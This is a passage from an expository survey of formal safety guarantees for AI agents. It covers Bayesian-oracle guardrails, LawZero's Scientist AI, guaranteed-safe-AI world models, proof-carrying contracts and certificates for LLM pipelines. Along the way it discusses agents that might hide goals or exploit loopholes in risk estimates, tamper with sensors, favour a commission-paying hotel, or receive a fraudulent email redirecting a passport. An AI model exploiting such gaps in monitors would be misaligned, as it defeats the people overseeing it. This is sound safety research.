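A kernel can express how similar two truck controllers are, because each has only a few settings. It is hard to imagine a kernel for everything a general AI system might do when it writes software, answers medical questions and sends emails. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a conditional certificate for this wider case. The certificate needs no norm bound, and its main premise is that the true theory of the world is among those under consideration and had enough weight at the start.

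### The most worrying theory that is still plausible

Bengio and colleagues explain the idea with a committee of experts that must decide whether an action is too dangerous. Each expert has a different theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and exactly one is right. Averaging the experts' estimates of the risk goes wrong whenever the right expert is in a small minority. The committee cannot understate the risk if it uses the highest estimate, because the right expert's estimate is among those compared. But a large committee will include an expert who expects every action to end in disaster, so the highest estimate is useful only if the committee first excludes theories that the evidence has made implausible.

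In the mathematical version, a theory τ gives a probability to every possible set of observations, and to the event that a given action causes harm. Each theory starts with a prior weight P(τ), and the weights add up to 1. After the data D arrive, Bayes' rule sets the new weight:

P(τ | D) is proportional to P(τ) · P_τ(D),

where P_τ(D) is the probability that theory τ gave to the data. A guardrail, which is a program that checks each action before the AI carries it out, then blocks the action if any theory that is still plausible gives it a chance of harm above a threshold C. Bengio and colleagues intend it as the verifier in a broader framework for guaranteed safe AI. It checks one action at a time because nobody can test every possible input in advance.

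### Two propositions

Proposition 3.3 assumes that each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. There may be infinitely many theories, provided they are countable, but they must all be distinct, and the true theory must have a prior weight above zero. The true theory's posterior weight then approaches 1, so after some number N of observations it exceeds any other theory's. From then on, the guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. That theory's weight is no greater than the true theory's, but its product is at least as high, so its predicted probability of harm must be at least as high as the true probability.

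The proposition does not specify N, and it gives no guarantee before N observations. It also assumes that observations are independent, but an AI that acts influences what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. Bengio and colleagues themselves call this assumption unrealistic.

Proposition 4.5 does without it. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight, heaviest first, and counts a theory as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. The number α is the plausibility cut-off. Write p for the prior weight of the true theory. If

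α < δ · p,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays plausible at every moment. The highest estimate of harm among the plausible theories is then never below the true probability, whatever action the AI proposes.

Besides the condition on α, the proposition requires the guardrail to calculate the weights exactly and "harm" in the true theory to mean what people mean by it. As in SafeOpt's certificate, δ covers only the risk that the data are misleading by chance.

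### Why the truth keeps its weight

The true theory can lose weight if the data happen to fit its rivals better. Its weight is multiplied by P_τ*(D) / m(D), where P_τ*(D) is the probability the true theory gave the data and m(D) is the weighted average of the probabilities all the theories gave. For the weight to fall to a hundredth of its initial value or less, m(D) must be at least 100 times P_τ*(D). Over all data sets for which this happens, the values of m(D) add up to at most 1, so the values of P_τ*(D) add up to at most 1/100. Since the true theory describes how the world generates data, such data sets turn up at most 1 percent of the time.

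This result covers a single moment, but the guardrail needs it to hold for all moments together. The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of the true theory's weight does not rise on average. Suppose a coin is fair and the true theory has weight 0.1, while a rival theory with weight 0.9 gives heads a probability of 90 percent. The reciprocal starts at 10. Heads would raise it to 17.2 and tails would lower it to 2.8, so its average after the toss is still 10.

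Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to a share price. If a share does not gain value on average, the chance that its price ever rises a hundredfold is at most 1 percent. Otherwise an investor could buy it, wait for the hundredfold rise, sell, and make a profit on average. So with probability at least 99 percent, the weight on the truth never falls below a hundredth of its prior value.

The true theory can do almost exactly this badly. Suppose it gives a particular first observation a probability of 1 percent, a rival with much more weight gives it a probability of 100 percent, and the two make the same predictions afterwards. That observation occurs one time in a hundred. When it does, the true theory loses about 99 percent of its weight and never recovers it, because no later observation can distinguish the two theories.

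### What a larger cut-off leaves out

If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a million and δ = 0.01, the condition requires α to be below 0.01 × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁸. This agrees with the proof, in which the true theory's weight stays at 10⁻⁸ or more with 99 percent probability. The combined weight of any group of theories is at most 1, so a theory with at least that weight passes the test.

Now suppose that unlucky data have reduced the truth's weight to 5 × 10⁻⁸, which has at most a 5 percent chance of happening. The AI proposes an action that has a 90 percent chance of causing harm under the true theory, but a 0.1 percent chance under each of the heavier theories, which together hold nearly all the weight. The guardrail's threshold C is 1 percent.

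| Cut-off α (just below) | Prior weight the truth needs for a 99% guarantee | Limit on the chance of ever losing the truth, if its prior weight is 10⁻⁶ | Highest plausible estimate of harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 90% | blocked |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 0.1% | allowed |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | none | 0.1% | allowed |

With the cut-off in the last row, the guardrail would have ignored the true theory before the first observation. A guardrail that averaged all the theories would also have allowed the action, because a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁸ hardly affects an average.

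A small α also has a drawback, because any theory that counts as plausible can block an action. If the leading theory has half the weight and α is 10⁻⁸, up to 50 million others can count as plausible. More data usually shorten the list. If a rival starts with the same weight as the true theory, and the true theory on average gives each observation a probability 1.1 times as high, the rival drops off the list after about 190 observations. The data do not remove a rival that has given every observation so far the same probability as the true theory.

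### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its features on the list, and every pull adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. They set the limit at the expected average reward of the best arm, a little over 4. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

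An episode lasted at most 25 pulls, and the agent favoured arms it expected to give high rewards. Each of the 1,024 possible lists began with the same weight. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails at several thresholds C. Two guardrails used the two propositions, one used the weighted average of all the theories' estimates, and a "cheating" one used the true probability of harm.

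The estimates can differ widely on the first pull. For an arm with five features, the chance of explosion is about 14 percent when averaged over all lists, but about 80 percent on the most worrying list, where all five features add to the reward.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | almost none at small C, many at C = 0.1 | generally higher than with averaging |
| Averaging | none at small C, frequent at larger C | generally lower than with cheating |
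| Proposition 4.5, α near 0 | few | low, because it rejects almost every action |
| Proposition 4.5, middling α | similar to averaging, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | similar to averaging, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
| Proposition 4.5, α near 1 | frequent | higher up to a point, then early deaths reduce it |
| Proposition 3.3 | few, as with α near 0 | low, as with α near 0 |

Even the cheating guardrail failed often at a threshold of C = 0.1, because small risks add up over many actions. If each of 25 pulls has a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93 percent. An AI that takes a million actions would need a threshold of about 10⁻⁸ per action to keep the total risk near 1 percent.

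In this game the prior weight of the truth is known to be 1/1,024. A 99 percent guarantee therefore requires α below about 10⁻⁵, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. Before the first pull, when all 1,024 lists have equal weight, a cut-off of α = 0.1 keeps only ten of them, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines which ten.

In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random and explosions did not end the episode. At larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm far more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an action's true chance of harm was 50 percent, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated it. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions, so it was a poor guide to how the guardrail would perform on more dangerous ones.

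The main premise also held in the game, because the simulation drew the hidden list from the same prior that the guardrails used. This favours averaging, since averages over a correct prior are right on average. The cautious rule should be most useful when the prior gave the truth a very low probability, but the experiment did not include such a case.

### Prior weight in place of the norm

A SafeOpt user calculates β from an asserted norm bound B, and a user of the Bayesian guardrail calculates α from an asserted prior weight p. Neither user can look the number up. Finding p would require knowing which theory is true, and a user who knew that would not need the guardrail. A cautious p, like a cautious B, can stop the system from doing anything, which tempts users to choose a less cautious value.

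The two numbers are also related mathematically. On a finite set of options, a GP prior gives a function f a probability density proportional to exp(−‖f‖²/2). A function with a norm of 5.3 therefore has about a millionth of the density of the function that is zero everywhere, and for a norm of 10 the fraction is about 2 × 10⁻²². A user who asserts that the norm is at most B is claiming that the true function is not too improbable under this prior, and a user who asserts p makes the same kind of claim about the true theory.

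The hidden dip also has a counterpart in two theories that agree on all the data and differ only about an action nobody has tried. If the cut-off excludes the more worrying theory, the guardrail relies on the prior to rule out the danger. If the cut-off includes that theory, the guardrail keeps blocking the action even if it is harmless. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent.

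The Bayesian bound has one advantage over SafeOpt's certificate, which is void if B is false. The chance of ever losing the true hypothesis is at most α/p, so a user who overestimates p by a factor of ten still has a guarantee of 90 percent instead of 99, though they won't know it is lower.

### A prior that includes every computable theory

If the truth is missing from the list, the weights can be badly misleading. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a prior with only two theories, one favouring heads and the other favouring tails equally strongly. If each theory gives its favoured side a probability of 90 percent, every flip multiplies the odds between them by 9 in one direction or the other. After 100 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 8, which gives odds of 43 million to one in favour of a false theory. Later flips can reverse the odds,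 and these reversals continue for ever.

The remedy is a prior so wide that it almost certainly includes the truth. It could cover every theory that a computer program can express, giving a program of n bits a weight of roughly 2⁻ⁿ. We then need to assume only that some program can calculate the true probabilities. Many scientists would accept this assumption, which is far weaker than a norm bound such as "norm below 5 under a Matérn kernel", so the Bayesian approach does escape the difficulty with norm bounds.

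But the cut-off still depends on how much weight the true theory has. A program of 20 bits gets a weight of about one in a million. A program of 1,000 bits, or 125 typed characters, gets about 10⁻³⁰¹, so α would have to be below about 10⁻³⁰³. A theory that covers physics, computers and human behaviour would surely be much longer. The user now has to assert a maximum length for the true theory instead of a norm bound.

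With so small a cut-off, the guardrail would block nearly every action that is new in some respect. Suppose it has learned so much that the true theory has nearly all the weight. Another theory could be identical except for an added clause saying that the proposed action causes a disaster. If nobody has tried the action, the data cannot count against that clause. If the clause takes k extra bits, this theory has about 2⁻ᵏ of the true theory's weight, so with α at 10⁻³⁰³ it remains plausible for any k up to about 1,000. Most actions can be described in 1,000 bits, so for nearly every new action, some plausible theory would predict a disaster.

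The calculation is also infeasible, because there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights and to find worrying theories quickly. The certificate would then depend on a further assumption about the networks' errors, and they ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

A wider prior does not settle what "harm" means either. One theory may describe when harm occurs and another when a sensor records it. As long as the sensor works, the two predict the same data. After the first failure, the data favour the theory about the sensor, which is the wrong one for safety. Until then, both remain plausible if α is small enough, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the sensor if the correct theory also counts tampering as harm.

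### LawZero's Scientist AI

Booth (2025), in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, reported that Yoshua Bengio had launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing Scientist AI. This system would predict what will happen without having goals of its own, and would serve as a guardrail for other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that Scientist AI check every action of an AI agent. The paper adds that more research is needed on whether this would guarantee absolute safety, especially if the agent hides its goals.

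The most detailed version so far is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They would train a predictor to approximate the Bayesian weights, and they still require the list to include at least one correct model of the world. They defend this premise by allowing theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, and giving shorter ones exponentially more weight. They argue that every known scientific model should be expressible in this way.

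However, the 2024 guardrail blocked answers based on the highest estimate of harm among the plausible theories, while the 2026 guardrail uses the predictor's single overall estimate. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by α or more, compared with giving no answer. (Here α is a limit on risk, not a plausibility cut-off. A value of 0.7 would allow a small probability to double.) LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the rule with a user who asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. If the system puts the chance that its answer leads to harm at 30 percent, it returns no prediction.

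This rule resembles the averaging guardrail in the bandit experiment. In the example with the three cut-offs, suppose the heavier theories assign the same risk of 0.1 percent whether or not the AI acts. The true theory's prediction of harm would then raise the log-odds by less than 0.0001, and the new rule would allow the action. Users no longer have to assert a prior weight to set a cut-off, but the guarantee becomes weaker in another way. It defines danger by the ideal Bayesian estimate given the available data, and the 2026 paper leaves open whether that estimate reflects the relevant hazards.

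The paper's main theorem bounds the chance of a different danger, that training produces a predictor which systematically understates harm. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training losses, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Bengio (2025) had already argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals of their own are exponentially rare.

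To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that harms 100 users, where the guardrail has to misjudge 100 messages to each. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of dangerous predictors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure depends heavily on independence. If a single mistaken belief about what upsets people caused all 10,000 errors, the share of dangerous predictors would equal the share that hold this belief, which could be one in a hundred.

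Neither number can be calculated in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones, and finding many would refute the claim that they are rare. As the 2026 paper acknowledges, such tests cannot establish the claim by themselves, just as measurements cannot confirm a norm bound.

Even a perfectly trained predictor is safe only if its guardrail keeps the total risk low over the whole period of use. Many answers that each pass the guardrail's test could together cause serious harm, so developers have to check or assume that the total risk stays low for each application. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or AI agents built on top of the predictor.

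## What do machine-checked proofs about AI agents assume?

Bengio and colleagues intended their 2024 guardrail as one part of a larger framework. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out that framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that developers of safety-critical AI should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone is not enough to meet them because testers may miss serious failures.

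A guarantee in this framework has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification formally defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program or procedure that proves the AI meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In the formal definition, the specification assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a world model m. This number could be the probability that the system never causes a certain kind of harm. The verifier calculates or estimates it. The formula does not include the real world, so a proof that ψ(π, m) is at least 0.999 applies only to m. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore also require m to include every future effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. The verifier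 does not check this requirement, so it remains an assumption.

How much a proof has to assume about the world depends on the task. Certifying a translation of a program from C to Rust requires a world model that describes the program's possible inputs and what an attacker can do, while certifying a system that diagnoses diseases requires one that describes the human body.

### SafeOpt as a small example

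SafeOpt has the same three parts. Its world model consists mainly of the kernel and the norm bound B, which define the set of score functions the drone might have. The specification is the threshold, f(x) ≥ h, and the verifier is the calculation of the lower confidence bound. When Fiedler and colleagues set the norm bound too low, the specification and the calculation were still correct. The unsafe trials occurred because the world model excluded the true function.

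Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible approaches to each part by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level | SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | a set of functions whose norm bound nobody can audit |
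| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts | 3 |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound bound with a proof that people can read and check | at least 9, a sound bound on the probability of failure |

They consider verifiers at level 8 or above necessary for strong guarantees. But the levels measure how safe an approach would be if developers implemented it successfully. SafeOpt's verifier keeps its level even if the norm bound is false, because its calculation is still sound, although it applies to the wrong set of functions.

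### When the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately. They first reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. For people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, it can list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to check the specification against each of them. They also calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps under the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99 percent if ε is 0.00001 and 37 percent if ε is 0.001.

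The calculation improves on SafeOpt's δ, which does not allow for a false premise. But someone now has to assert a value for ε, and an estimate from ordinary operation may be too low for the actions an AI later chooses. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has trained in the main corridor of a warehouse. The prospect of a high reward leads it to a rarely used shortcut, where its world model has hardly any data. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, although forklifts that the robot has never seen may be driving there.

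According to Delgrange, current methods for verifying safety during learning rely on strong assumptions about the environment that do not hold in open-ended settings. The proposed remedy is to keep estimating the model's error during operation and to mark routes like the shortcut as uncertified. SafeOpt does something similar with its band, which widens with distance from the options it has tried. But a robot that has never driven through the shortcut has no data from there to calibrate its error estimate.

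Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it could, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument makes it likely that such models can exist, but not that people could audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

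Experience with SafeOpt only partly supports this last argument. The first paper already stated the norm bound explicitly, but that did not help anyone judge its value. Stating a premise explicitly helps most when someone can check it, as with the braking rates in the rule for following distance.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling the remaining errors by monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if the world model appears inaccurate. A self-driving car could detect an icy road this way and slow down. Monitoring cannot help if the first sign of the error is the accident, as it would be with a hidden dip in the drone's score.

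### An agent that has to prove each step

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies this framework to AI agents that act through software tools, such as programs that make payments or send documents. The world model then has to describe only how the tools can affect what a contract protects.

In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The contract has three clauses. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the designated consulate. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a language model and a prompt that both sides choose when they sign. The agency receives a separate 300 euros once the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate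 refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 euros back.

The agent works inside the Airlock, a program that holds the passport and the 300 euros and controls all the tools. Both sides can inspect its code and verify that this code is running. For every operation, the agent must submit a formal proof that the clauses will hold throughout. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

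Let C(s) mean that the records s satisfy the clauses, and let D(s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, an operation that starts from s may pass through s′. The agent then has to prove, for every s that satisfies C and is compatible with what it can see,

C(s′) for every s′ with D(s, s′),

and that at least one such s′ exists. Without the second condition, an operation outside the scope of the model would pass automatically, because there would be no s′ to check. SafeOpt's test has a similar form, with the confidence band in place of the tool's model. (Between the agent's request and the operation, the records may also change, so the full statement covers those changes too.)

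For payments, the statement reduces to arithmetic. If the agent has already committed 1,400 euros, it can book a room for up to 600. It can spend 900 euros on the first night and 500 on each of the others. A fixed limit of 600 euros a night would also protect the budget, but it would forbid this plan.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the system with an agent that first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the required statement is false and cannot be proved. The language model then gives the hotel a 5, and asking again returns the recorded 5. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that request because the recipient is not the consulate. The Airlock does not have to detect that the agent is biased or the email fraudulent.

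### Four premises that keep the records within the contract

Theorem 1 concerns the records. If its four premises are true, the clauses hold from when the contract starts until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof goes through the operations one by one.

Suppose the records satisfy the clauses when an operation begins. The checker has accepted a proof of the required statement, and it accepts only true statements (A1, sound checking). The operation that runs is the one the proof covers (A4, execution integrity). While it runs, the records pass only through states in the tool's model (A2, coverage). All those states satisfy the clauses, so the records still satisfy them when the operation ends. Between the agent's operations, the Airlock's control routine ensures that the records continue to satisfy the clauses, and it activates the contract only when the clauses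 hold (A3, initialization and control).

The theorem contains no failure probability. Like LoSBO's guarantee, it is deterministic if its premises are true.

Coverage has the same role as the norm bound in SafeOpt, because it limits what the outside world can do. In another of the paper's examples, an agent runs computing jobs in the cloud, and the premise is a limit on how fast the bill can rise. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, the jobs cost at most 60 euros an hour, and stopping them takes ten minutes. To wait half an hour before checking the bill again, the Airlock must keep 40 euros in reserve, 30 for the wait and 10 for stopping, so it can wait only if the bill is at most 960 euros. If the jobs actually cost 120 euros an hour, a bill of 960 euros will reach 1,020 by the end of the wait, even though the check was correct under the model.

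This is the same calculation as SafeOpt's slope rule, with time in place of distance between settings, and it has the same dilemma. A model that allows the price to rise to any level would certainly include the true price, but the agent could then never prove that a job stays within the budget. Unlike SafeOpt's slope limit, the hourly price comes from a cloud provider's price list, where the customer can look it up.

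### From the records to the world

The records can satisfy every clause even when they don't match the family's bank account. Theorem 3 therefore adds two premises to extend the guarantee from the records to the world. Fidelity (A5) requires the records to describe the world correctly when the contract starts and during every operation. Adequacy (A6) requires the world to be safe, in the sense the parties have specified, whenever compliant records describe it correctly.

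For the budget, the Airlock keeps a ledger of payment instructions. Each instruction has a spending limit, and fidelity consists of two inequalities:

amount charged ≤ limit issued by the payment provider ≤ amount reserved in the ledger.

The second inequality holds because the Airlock's payment routine writes each entry before it contacts the provider. If the routine waited for a receipt before writing the entry, the merchant could charge the account before the ledger showed anything. The first inequality depends on the payment provider. Adequacy then follows by addition, because the charges total at most the sum of the reservations, which the clause limits to 2,000 euros.

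If the agent has reserved 900, 500 and 500 euros, and the provider lets merchants exceed each limit by 10 percent, the total charge can reach 2,090 euros, even though the ledger shows 1,900 and every proof was correct. Ciliberto and colleagues advise including any such tolerance in the ledger. The first two bookings would then reserve 990 and 550 euros, and the third could have a limit of at most 418 euros.

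Fidelity also depends on what a record means. Suppose a booking service confirms a hotel room on Monday and the hotel cancels it on Tuesday. The record is still true if it means that the service confirmed the room on Monday, but false if it means that the hotel is holding the room. Authenticating the confirmation establishes who sent it, but does not oblige the hotel to keep the room.

The mathematical part of adequacy can be proved, as it is for the budget, but that proof doesn't show that the specified protection is what the family wants. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates and destinations. Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Its formal goal requires a granted visa and a booked hotel for each night, but it doesn't require the three hotels to be in the same city. The language model's ratings might take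 location into account, but the proof uses only the recorded number.

### Who answers for each premise

Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to review the premises before signing and to record, for each one that remains, the evidence for it, who accepts responsibility, and what happens if it fails. They distinguish four ways of dealing with a premise: proving it from more specific conditions, assigning it to a named party, reducing the risk through tests or monitoring, and knowingly accepting the risk. For the travel contract, the arrangement could be as follows.

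| Premise | Meaning in the travel contract | Support |
|---|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | The checker accepts only true statements | Several independent checkers have to agree, so that one sound checker is enough |
| A2, coverage | The tools' models include everything that can happen to the records | The tools' developers prove it, on conditions that outside services have to meet |
| A3, initialization and control | The Airlock starts with compliant records and keeps them compliant between operations | The Airlock checks a proof of this at startup |
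| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock runs only the operations it has checked | The Airlock's provider answers for it, and both sides verify the running software |
| A5, fidelity | The ledger, the passport log and the booking records match reality | The payment provider, the booking service and the hotel each answer for their part |
| A6, adequacy | The clauses protect what the family wants to protect | A proof covers the formula, and both sides accept the risk that it omits something |

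The main advantage of these premises over a norm bound is that the parties responsible for them can act to make them true. A payment provider can program its system to refuse any charge above the limit, and a hotel can hold the reserved room. Nobody chooses the RKHS norm of a drone's score function, so an engineer who accepts responsibility for "norm at most 10" can only pay for the damage if the norm turns out to be higher.

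Ciliberto and colleagues note that an agreement to answer for a failure helps allocate its cost but does not replace evidence that the service respects its limits. A family should ask for stronger evidence that the service will not disclose a passport than that it will stay within budget, because money can make up for overspending but cannot undo a disclosure.

Ciliberto and colleagues have formalized their proofs in Lean, a widely used proof assistant. They have not yet measured how often such contracts match what the parties meant, or how often agents find the required proofs in time. Under the theorem, an agent that cannot find a proof does no harm, but it also fails to complete its task, such as booking a hotel.

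### Premises about the judgement of an AI

Companies also use language models in pipelines where no institution such as a hotel or bank can vouch for the crucial step. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes Lean certificates for such pipelines and sorts the certificates' assumptions into four tiers.

The first tier contains the three basic axioms of Lean's logic that the certificates may use. The second contains standard mathematical theorems that the software accepts without proof until someone adds a suitable Lean proof. The third contains assumptions from cryptography, for example that nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint. The fourth contains judgements by AI models or human experts. Koomullil expects further work to remove the assumptions in the second and third tiers, but regards the fourth as permanent, because removing it would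 require a formal theory of when a statement in ordinary language is correct.

Lean can list all the axioms a proof depends on, so an auditor can see the assumptions without rerunning the AI. Of 46 formal statements in the software, 17 depend on no axioms. The other 29 use Lean's axioms and, in some cases, assumptions from the other tiers.

One of the certificates covers answers that an AI bases on retrieved documents. Suppose an answer claims that a patient's kidney value of 22 is within the permitted range for a drug, but the drug's label requires at least 25. The system splits the answer into separate claims, and an AI judge estimates whether each document supports or contradicts each claim. The theorem guarantees that the system releases an answer only if the share of contradicted claims, weighted by importance, stays below a limit. It covers only the arithmetic on the judge's verdicts,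 so if the judge misses the contradiction, the system releases the wrong claim with a formally valid certificate.

Tests can support such a premise, but only for texts like those tested. In Koomullil's test on questions from a public benchmark, the system caught every inserted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4 percent of the sound answers. The paper recommends re-evaluating the judge every month and whenever the model or the document collection changes. This premise is easier to investigate than a norm bound because a tester can compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts.

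A proof without axioms can still depend on premises. The certificate for agents' actions uses no axioms, because its assumptions are in the conditions that people write for each tool. In a simulated file system, the checks blocked 12 of 18 unsafe actions, short of the 95 percent target set in advance. A simple list of forbidden commands blocked 5. Of the six unsafe actions that passed the checks, five were deletions within the permitted number, and one was a kind of move for which nobody had written the relevant condition. Every permitted action satisfied the written conditions, so the theorem held, and the failure was one of adequacy, in the terms of the travel contract.

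### A certificate that works for long texts

Koomullil's sensitivity certificate resembles SafeOpt's slope rule more closely. Many search systems use an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. These systems rank documents by how similar their lists are to the query's list. The certificate is meant to guarantee that harmless rewording of a query does not change this similarity too much.

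The user supplies a list of rewordings that keep the query's meaning, and the system measures how far each one moves the query's vector. R is the largest of these distances. By the theorem, no rewording on the list changes the query's similarity to any document by more than R. If the similarity is 0.84 and the required minimum is 0.70, an R of 0.10 means the similarity stays at or above 0.74 for every rewording on the list. With an R of 0.35, it could fall to 0.49, so the certificate does not cover the decision. This is a slope rule with L = 1. That value follows from a standard inequality because the system scales every document's vector to length 1, so nobody has to assert it.

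A small R is not enough to make the encoder useful, because an encoder that gave every text the same numbers would have R = 0 and could not tell any two queries apart. Koomullil therefore adds a condition that every listed edit that changes the meaning must move the query farther than any rewording that preserves it. If this fails, a tolerance wide enough for all the harmless rewordings also lets through at least one query with a different meaning. Koomullil sometimes calls this condition the certificate's premise. The proof of the limit on similarity does not use it, but it is needed to treat the limit as evidence that the system responds to meaning.

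For the first test, GPT-5 took 209 questions of 10 to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote 40 variants of each, 25 that kept the meaning and 15 that changed it. A panel of three other AI models checked the variants. The second test used 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens each. Two encoders processed all the texts.

| Result | Short questions | Long paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Condition held, commercial encoder | 29.7% | 100% (64 of 64) |
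| Condition held, open-weight encoder | 19.6% | 98.4% (63 of 64) |
| Rewording changed the ten best results, commercial encoder | 81.2% | 62.6% |
| Rewording changed the ten best results, open-weight encoder | 84.8% | 73.3% |

Koomullil attributes the difference to how encoders handle short texts. Adding the single word "not" to a short question reverses its meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may change nearly all the words. The encoder responds mostly to the words, so it often places the paraphrase farther from the original than the negated question. The kind of edit also matters. With the commercial encoder, the condition held for 96.7 percent of the short questions when the harmless edits changed only things like spacing and punctuation and the harmful ones replaced a name. It held for 45 percent when the harmless edits were full paraphrases and the harmful ones altered a single detail,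 such as a date.

A developer who had tested the condition only on long paragraphs could therefore have been badly wrong about short questions. But unlike a norm bound, this condition can be measured without risk for each query before the system uses it. Koomullil proposes reporting the result with every answer, so the user's rules can block the answer if the condition fails.

The measurement covers only the variants on the list. Adding harmless rewordings can only increase the largest harmless distance, and adding harmful edits can only decrease the smallest harmful distance. A longer list can therefore refute the condition but cannot establish it for all possible wordings, just as more measurements of the drone can only raise the lower limit on the norm.

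The last two rows of the table show a different gap. Even for long paragraphs, where the condition almost always held, most rewordings changed the top ten results. The theorem limits how much each similarity score can change, but changes within that limit can still reorder documents with nearly equal scores, so a user who cares about which documents appear needs a further guarantee.

### Harms that premises about the surroundings cannot cover

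SafeOpt's premises concern the drone, its sensors and the safe starting point. The six premises of the travel contract concern the checker, the tools, the records and the contract. A seventh premise, isolation (A7), requires that the agent can affect the protected system only through operations that the Airlock has checked. Without isolation, coverage and fidelity would have to allow for anything the agent might do directly. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given all seven premises, the guarantee holds for every agent, including a malicious one. The family can therefore judge the premises once, and the agency can later replace its agent with a more capable one without a new safety argument.

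Other guarantees depend on what an AI is like inside. The theorem behind LawZero's predictor assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, and Koomullil's fourth tier assumes that an AI judge is right. Such assumptions are hard to establish, so avoiding them is a real advantage. But a certificate based only on the agent's surroundings cannot cover harms that depend on what the agent is trying to do within its limits.

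If the hotel that pays the commission had a rating of 7 and cost 900 euros, the agent could book it even if a better hotel cost 600. The agent could also do nothing, and the family would get the 300 euros back after 30 days but have no trip. People outside the contract may have no protection. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that enforceable commitments can sustain harmful coordination or make threats more credible, and that somebody other than the Airlock has to decide which agreements to permit.

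Harm from the content of a permitted message is harder still to cover. Suppose a medical assistant may write only to its own patient, and it recommends ten times the right dose. The clause about recipients holds, and the records are accurate. To cover the patient's reaction, the tool's model would have to include everything a reader might do in response, and then hardly any message could pass. The contract could instead require an expert model to approve each message, as it does for hotels. The approval would be easy to record and use in a proof, but the patient's protection would depend on the expert model's medical judgement, which is again a premise about an AI.

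## Do the same failures occur in other certified systems?

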